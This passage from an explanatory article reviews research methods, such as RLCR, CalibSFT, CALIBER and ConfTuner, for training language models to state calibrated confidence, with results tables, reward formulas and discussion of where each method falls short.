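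Damani and colleagues confirmed this with a guessing game in which the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and predicted the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. The version trained with the logarithmic penalty learned to give the invalid answer nearly every time and got nothing right. The version trained with the squared penalty kept guessing and got 34.4% right, with an ECE of 0.02. The logarithmic version did not fail this way on HotpotQA, where it got 59.5% right, against 62.1% for the squared one.

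### What RLCR achieved

For the main experiment, the researchers trained the model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. They had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The model wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and then its confidence. The researchers tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

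| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets accuracy | Other sets ECE | Other sets AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right answers only, with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

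RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. On the other datasets, it halved the error left by ordinary training, but an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.21 is still too high for a user who takes the model's stated confidence at face value.

The Brier score on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.21. The model could have achieved most of that improvement by stating its overall accuracy, 62%, on every question, which would score 0.24. The rise in AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69 is better evidence that the model learned something about individual answers.

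Training on mathematics gave a similar pattern. RLCR had an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics, compared with 0.26 for training on right answers only, and 0.25 compared with 0.49 on five other sets. But the separate classifier, a second 7-billion-parameter model trained on answers marked right or wrong, was better than RLCR at ranking right mathematics answers above wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67).

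The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09 and its responses became less than half as long. Adding the analysis to the model trained only for correct answers lowered ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. RLCR was less effective on HotpotQA with the newer Qwen3-8B, lowering ECE from 0.36 to 0.23 and raising AUROC from 0.53 to 0.58.

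An independent study, *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), got a large improvement with RLCR's reward, written in the expanded form $2c - c^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one. On factual questions, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166, well below the 0.23 the model would score by always stating its average accuracy as its confidence. The share of wrong answers with confidence above 70% fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

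Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write a marker during its reasoning whenever it was unsure of a fact. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and none with it. Writing the marker therefore earns more points on average when the chance of being right is below about 57%. After training, 59% of wrong answers came with the marker, up from 38%. Average accuracy over six question sets rose from 18% to 29%. However, the untrained model gave its answer in the required format only 59% of the time, so better formatting could account for the whole rise.

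### Models can't learn from numbers they never state

Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence figures that a model writes. Wang, Luo and colleagues found that this limits RLCR, because reasoning models start with their stated confidence clustered at a few high values. This is a milder form of the saturation seen in small untrained models.

Suppose a model can choose among several confidence values on a given question. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that it states value $i$, $u_i$ the expected reward for that value, and $J$ the average reward over all the values it might state. The push that training gives to the model's internal score for value $i$, written $\eta_i$, is

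$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

A value the model rarely states has a tiny $\pi_i$, so it gets a tiny push even if it is the best choice. For example, say a model has a 30% chance of being right and states 95% confidence in 99 runs out of 100 and 30% in the other. The push towards 30% is about 0.004. If the model stated the two values equally often, the push would be about 0.106, or 25 times as large. In practice, training may never compare the two values. With 32 responses per question, the number Damani and colleagues used, 72% of groups would contain no response stating 30%.

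Wang, Luo and colleagues observed this when they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on mathematics. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not improve, and the number of different confidence values per question stayed low. The model had moved its confidence among a few values until the average about matched its accuracy. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

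#### Widening the range before the reward

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a stage of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate prepared examples before reinforcement learning begins. The researchers collect 50 responses to each question from the model, mark them, and replace the confidence in each response with a target:

$$c^* = 0.5\,q + 0.5\,z$$

Here $q$ is the share of the 50 responses that are right and $z$ is the mark for this response. If the model solves a question 30% of the time, a right answer gets a target of 0.15 + 0.5 = 0.65 and a wrong one gets 0.15. The average target is 0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.30, which matches the success rate, so the targets reflect how hard the question is while still being higher for right answers.

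About 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1, because the model answered many questions correctly either every time or never. To stop the model from learning only those extremes, the researchers drew equal numbers of examples for every target value. They trained it on the confidence figure in all the examples, but on the reasoning and answer only in the correct ones, so that it wouldn't imitate its own mistakes.

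They then applied five confidence-training methods, with and without CalibSFT first, and tested the models on 16 benchmarks, eight in mathematics and eight on general questions outside the training domain. The table shows two of the methods. DCPO, like CalibSFT, trains confidence towards a mixture of the question's success rate and the mark for the answer.

| Training | Mathematics accuracy | Mathematics ECE | Mathematics AUROC | General accuracy | General ECE | General AUROC |
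|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Right answers only | 64.2% | 0.315 | 0.732 | 43.9% | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 | 46.4% | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| RLCR after CalibSFT | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |
| DCPO | 64.7% | 0.122 | 0.782 | 44.0% | 0.324 | 0.681 |
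| DCPO after CalibSFT | 64.8% | 0.104 | 0.851 | 44.8% | 0.173 | 0.728 |

CalibSFT improved average ECE, Brier score and AUROC for all five methods on both groups of benchmarks, without lowering average accuracy. On general questions, ECE ended up between 0.173 and 0.189 for every method. Ranking improved much less there, with AUROC rising by 0.008 to 0.046.

On general questions, CalibSFT alone greatly reduced ECE but lowered AUROC. This may be because a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones will learn to state 65% on some and 15% on others more or less at random. The reinforcement learning stage that follows then has a wide range of confidence values to compare, but those values aren't yet informative.

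Even the combined method needs a lot of improvement outside mathematics. RLCR after CalibSFT had a Brier score of 0.232 on the general questions. Always stating 46%, the model's average accuracy on those questions, would score 0.248. RLCR without CalibSFT did worse than that, at 0.311.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

A mixed target like the one above combines in one number how often the model solves this kind of problem and whether this particular answer is right. *CALIBER*, published in June 2026 by researchers at Cohere Labs, separates the two by having the model state one confidence before it starts reasoning and another after it has answered. Suppose three of ten responses to a question are right. The target for the early confidence is 0.30 in all ten, while the target for the late confidence is 1 in the three right responses and 0 in the seven wrong ones.

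Training the early and late confidence figures together failed at first. The early figure's target is the same for every response to a question, so its rewards hardly differed between responses, and the rewards for the late figure and the answer outweighed them. The early figure ended up taking only a handful of values. The researchers therefore trained the early figure alone for the first 400 of 500 steps in a 7-billion-parameter model, and for the first 100 steps in a 30-billion-parameter one.

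They compared the late figure with their own versions of earlier methods under the same training conditions. All the models trained on mathematics with numerical answers. These are results for the larger model:

| Training | Mathematics ECE | Mathematics AUROC | GPQA ECE | GPQA AUROC | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 0.162 | 0.528 | 0.400 | 0.503 | 0.418 | 0.509 |
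| RLCR | 0.029 | 0.807 | 0.130 | 0.618 | 0.144 | 0.808 |
| DCPO, simplified | 0.027 | 0.811 | 0.100 | 0.697 | 0.119 | 0.839 |
| CALIBER | 0.022 | 0.797 | 0.025 | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.857 |

The three confidence-training methods performed too similarly on mathematics to rank, especially since the researchers chose which version of each model to report by its scores on the same mathematics questions. CALIBER's advantage on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is more convincing because the researchers didn't use those questions to choose the versions. All the methods failed on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, where the CALIBER model got 5% right and still had an ECE of 0.40.

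The researchers swapped the targets to test whether they needed to match their positions. Calibration outside mathematics got worse for both model sizes. In the larger model, ECE rose from 0.025 to 0.143 on GPQA and from 0.111 to 0.256 on TriviaQA. The swapped run is described as having 400 steps of preliminary training, while the larger CALIBER model had 100, so the schedule may account for some of that difference.

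Reasoning moved the smaller CALIBER model's confidence in the right direction, but not by much. Outside mathematics, the model raised its confidence by an average of 5.0 percentage points when its answer was right and lowered it by 3.6 when its answer was wrong. The rest of its confidence after reasoning was already present before it had worked out an answer.

*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) describes a more extreme case in models that answer questions about images. When the researchers replaced a model's answer with a very different one, the model's confidence barely changed in 58% to 72% of cases. After a form of calibration training, the share rose to between 78% and 89%. Calibration can evidently improve even as a model's confidence depends less on the answer it is rating, although this may be less true of models that reason only about text.

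### Teaching the number from examples

Supervised methods avoid the trial and error of reinforcement learning, but they require choosing a target confidence for each training example. An obvious choice is how often the model gets the question right over repeated runs. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a preregistered test of this idea on Gemma 3 4B, a small model that doesn't reason at length. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, and the number of right answers to each question set its target confidence, between 5% and 95%.

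The plan allowed only questions whose most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn false answers. But this removed nearly all the low confidence targets. After training, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points. After seeing this result, Cacioli dropped the filter, and AUROC rose to 0.774. The model then stated either 5% or 95% on almost every question. It was right on 22% of the answers it rated at 5% and 77% of those it rated at 95%, so its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well but was a poor estimate of the probability of being right. As with CalibSFT, a model needs examples of low confidence to learn when to state it.

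#### ConfTuner

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, do without target numbers. They take the probability $q_i$ that the model would write each whole percentage $i$ from 0 to 100, and minimise the average squared error over all of them:

$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i \left(z - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

The expected loss is lowest when the model always writes the percentage closest to its true chance of being right. Because the formula covers every percentage, training doesn't depend on which one the model happens to write, though rarely used percentages still get small updates.

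Three non-reasoning models were trained on HotpotQA. In Llama-3.1-8B, ECE fell from 0.480 to 0.041 on HotpotQA and from 0.190 to 0.039 on TriviaQA, which was not used in the training. It hardly changed, from 0.147 to 0.139, on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions with implicit reasoning steps. Qwen2.5-7B improved much less and still had an ECE of 0.421 on HotpotQA after training.

#### Stating what a probe reads

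Xi and colleagues taught a model to state the confidence estimate of the TriviaQA probe described earlier, so that users don't need access to the model's activations.

They had the reasoning model answer each training question 20 times and scored every response with the probe. They then replaced the stated confidence with that score wherever it appeared, both in the reasoning and at the end of the response. In one response, the model wrongly named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture (it was Glasgow) and stated 85% confidence. The probe scored the response 0.665, so they changed 85% to 66%. A second model discarded examples whose wording no longer fitted the number, such as "definitely true" beside 35%. Finally, they took the version of the model from before its reasoning training and fine-tuned it on 10,000 of the edited responses.

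The table compares this with other training targets for Qwen3-14B. The right-hand columns show averages over three sets of factual questions the model had not been trained on.

| Source of the confidence | TriviaQA ECE | Other facts ECE | Other facts AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original statement | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Original statement, rescaled on TriviaQA | 0.013 | 0.274 | 0.714 |
| Trained on success rate over repeated runs | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
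| Trained on agreement between runs | 0.063 | 0.236 | 0.753 |
| ConfTuner | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.815 |
| Trained on the probe's score | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Trained on the probe's average for the question | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 |

Training on the unedited numbers left ECE at 0.522 on the unfamiliar questions, so the improvement came from the probe's scores. ConfTuner ranked answers better, but it trains only the final number. When its model also stated a confidence during the reasoning, the two numbers differed by more than 20 points in 28% of cases, compared with 0.1% for the model trained on probe scores.

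The probe's score was a better target than the success rate, which is surprising because the success rate more accurately estimates how often the model gets a training question right. Xi and colleagues suggest that the model can learn to reproduce the probe's score on new questions because the score depends on information already present in the model's activations. They suggest that the success rate also varies for reasons those activations don't reflect, and that the model can only memorise this variation question by question.

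Even after training on the probe's scores, Qwen3-14B, like the probe, failed to detect errors that it made consistently. The probe's scale also did not carry over from trivia to mathematics, although its ranking did.

### What trained confidence tracks on unfamiliar questions

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, offer an explanation for both the limited transfer and the blind spot. They trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. Their measure of accuracy was the probability that a model assigned to the correct option. They compared each prediction with this probability and with a measure of how consistent the model's answers would be:

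$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}$$

Here $M$ is the number of options and $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread. Consistency is 0 if every option is equally likely and 1 if the model always chooses the same one.

When a model is firmly wrong, its consistency is high but its accuracy is low. If it gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others, its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is correct and 0.01 if it isn't.

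On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, confidence tracked accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B, confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions about specialties it had not trained on, its confidence tracked consistency (0.94) more closely than accuracy (0.81). Models trained on arithmetic also switched to tracking consistency when Yax and colleagues tested them on science and medicine. Across individual questions, the further a question was from the training data, the closer confidence came to consistency.

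Consistency is a reasonable substitute for accuracy, because a model that has learned a subject well usually gives the same right answer each time. It can also be measured on any question, since it depends only on how strongly the model favours one answer over the others. But a model can also learn a false answer from its training text and give it just as consistently. If a model answers "Solon" in ten runs out of ten, a confidence figure based on consistency will be high whether or not that answer is right. On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence was often far too high where it consistently chose a wrong option.

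Training on graded questions can correct a model's overconfidence on the topics those questions cover. A model that repeatedly gets early Athenian history wrong in training can learn to state low confidence on that topic. This doesn't teach it to detect confident errors about medicine, because nothing in its answers distinguishes those errors from knowledge. More varied questions might cover more of its weak subjects, but it would still need outside grading to correct its confidence.

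This explains verbal confidence only by analogy, because the models answered without reasoning, predicted their accuracy before answering, and gave the prediction through a trained probe instead of in words. A reasoning model could find evidence against a firm belief while working through a question, which these models could not do. The consistent errors that Xi and colleagues found in Qwen3-14B show that reasoning doesn't always provide that evidence.

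### Is this training used in released models?

Research groups have released models trained this way, including research models with about 7 billion parameters from Damani and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The closest link to a commercial developer is *CALIBER*, whose two models use Cohere's Command R7B and North Mini Code architectures. The paper presents them as experiments and doesn't describe the method as part of a Cohere product.

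It is an open question whether the companies behind the leading closed models train them to state accurate confidence, and the models' behaviour can't settle it. For example, o3's unusually low confidence on *Humanity's Last Exam* could come from a reward like RLCR's or from an unrelated change in training.
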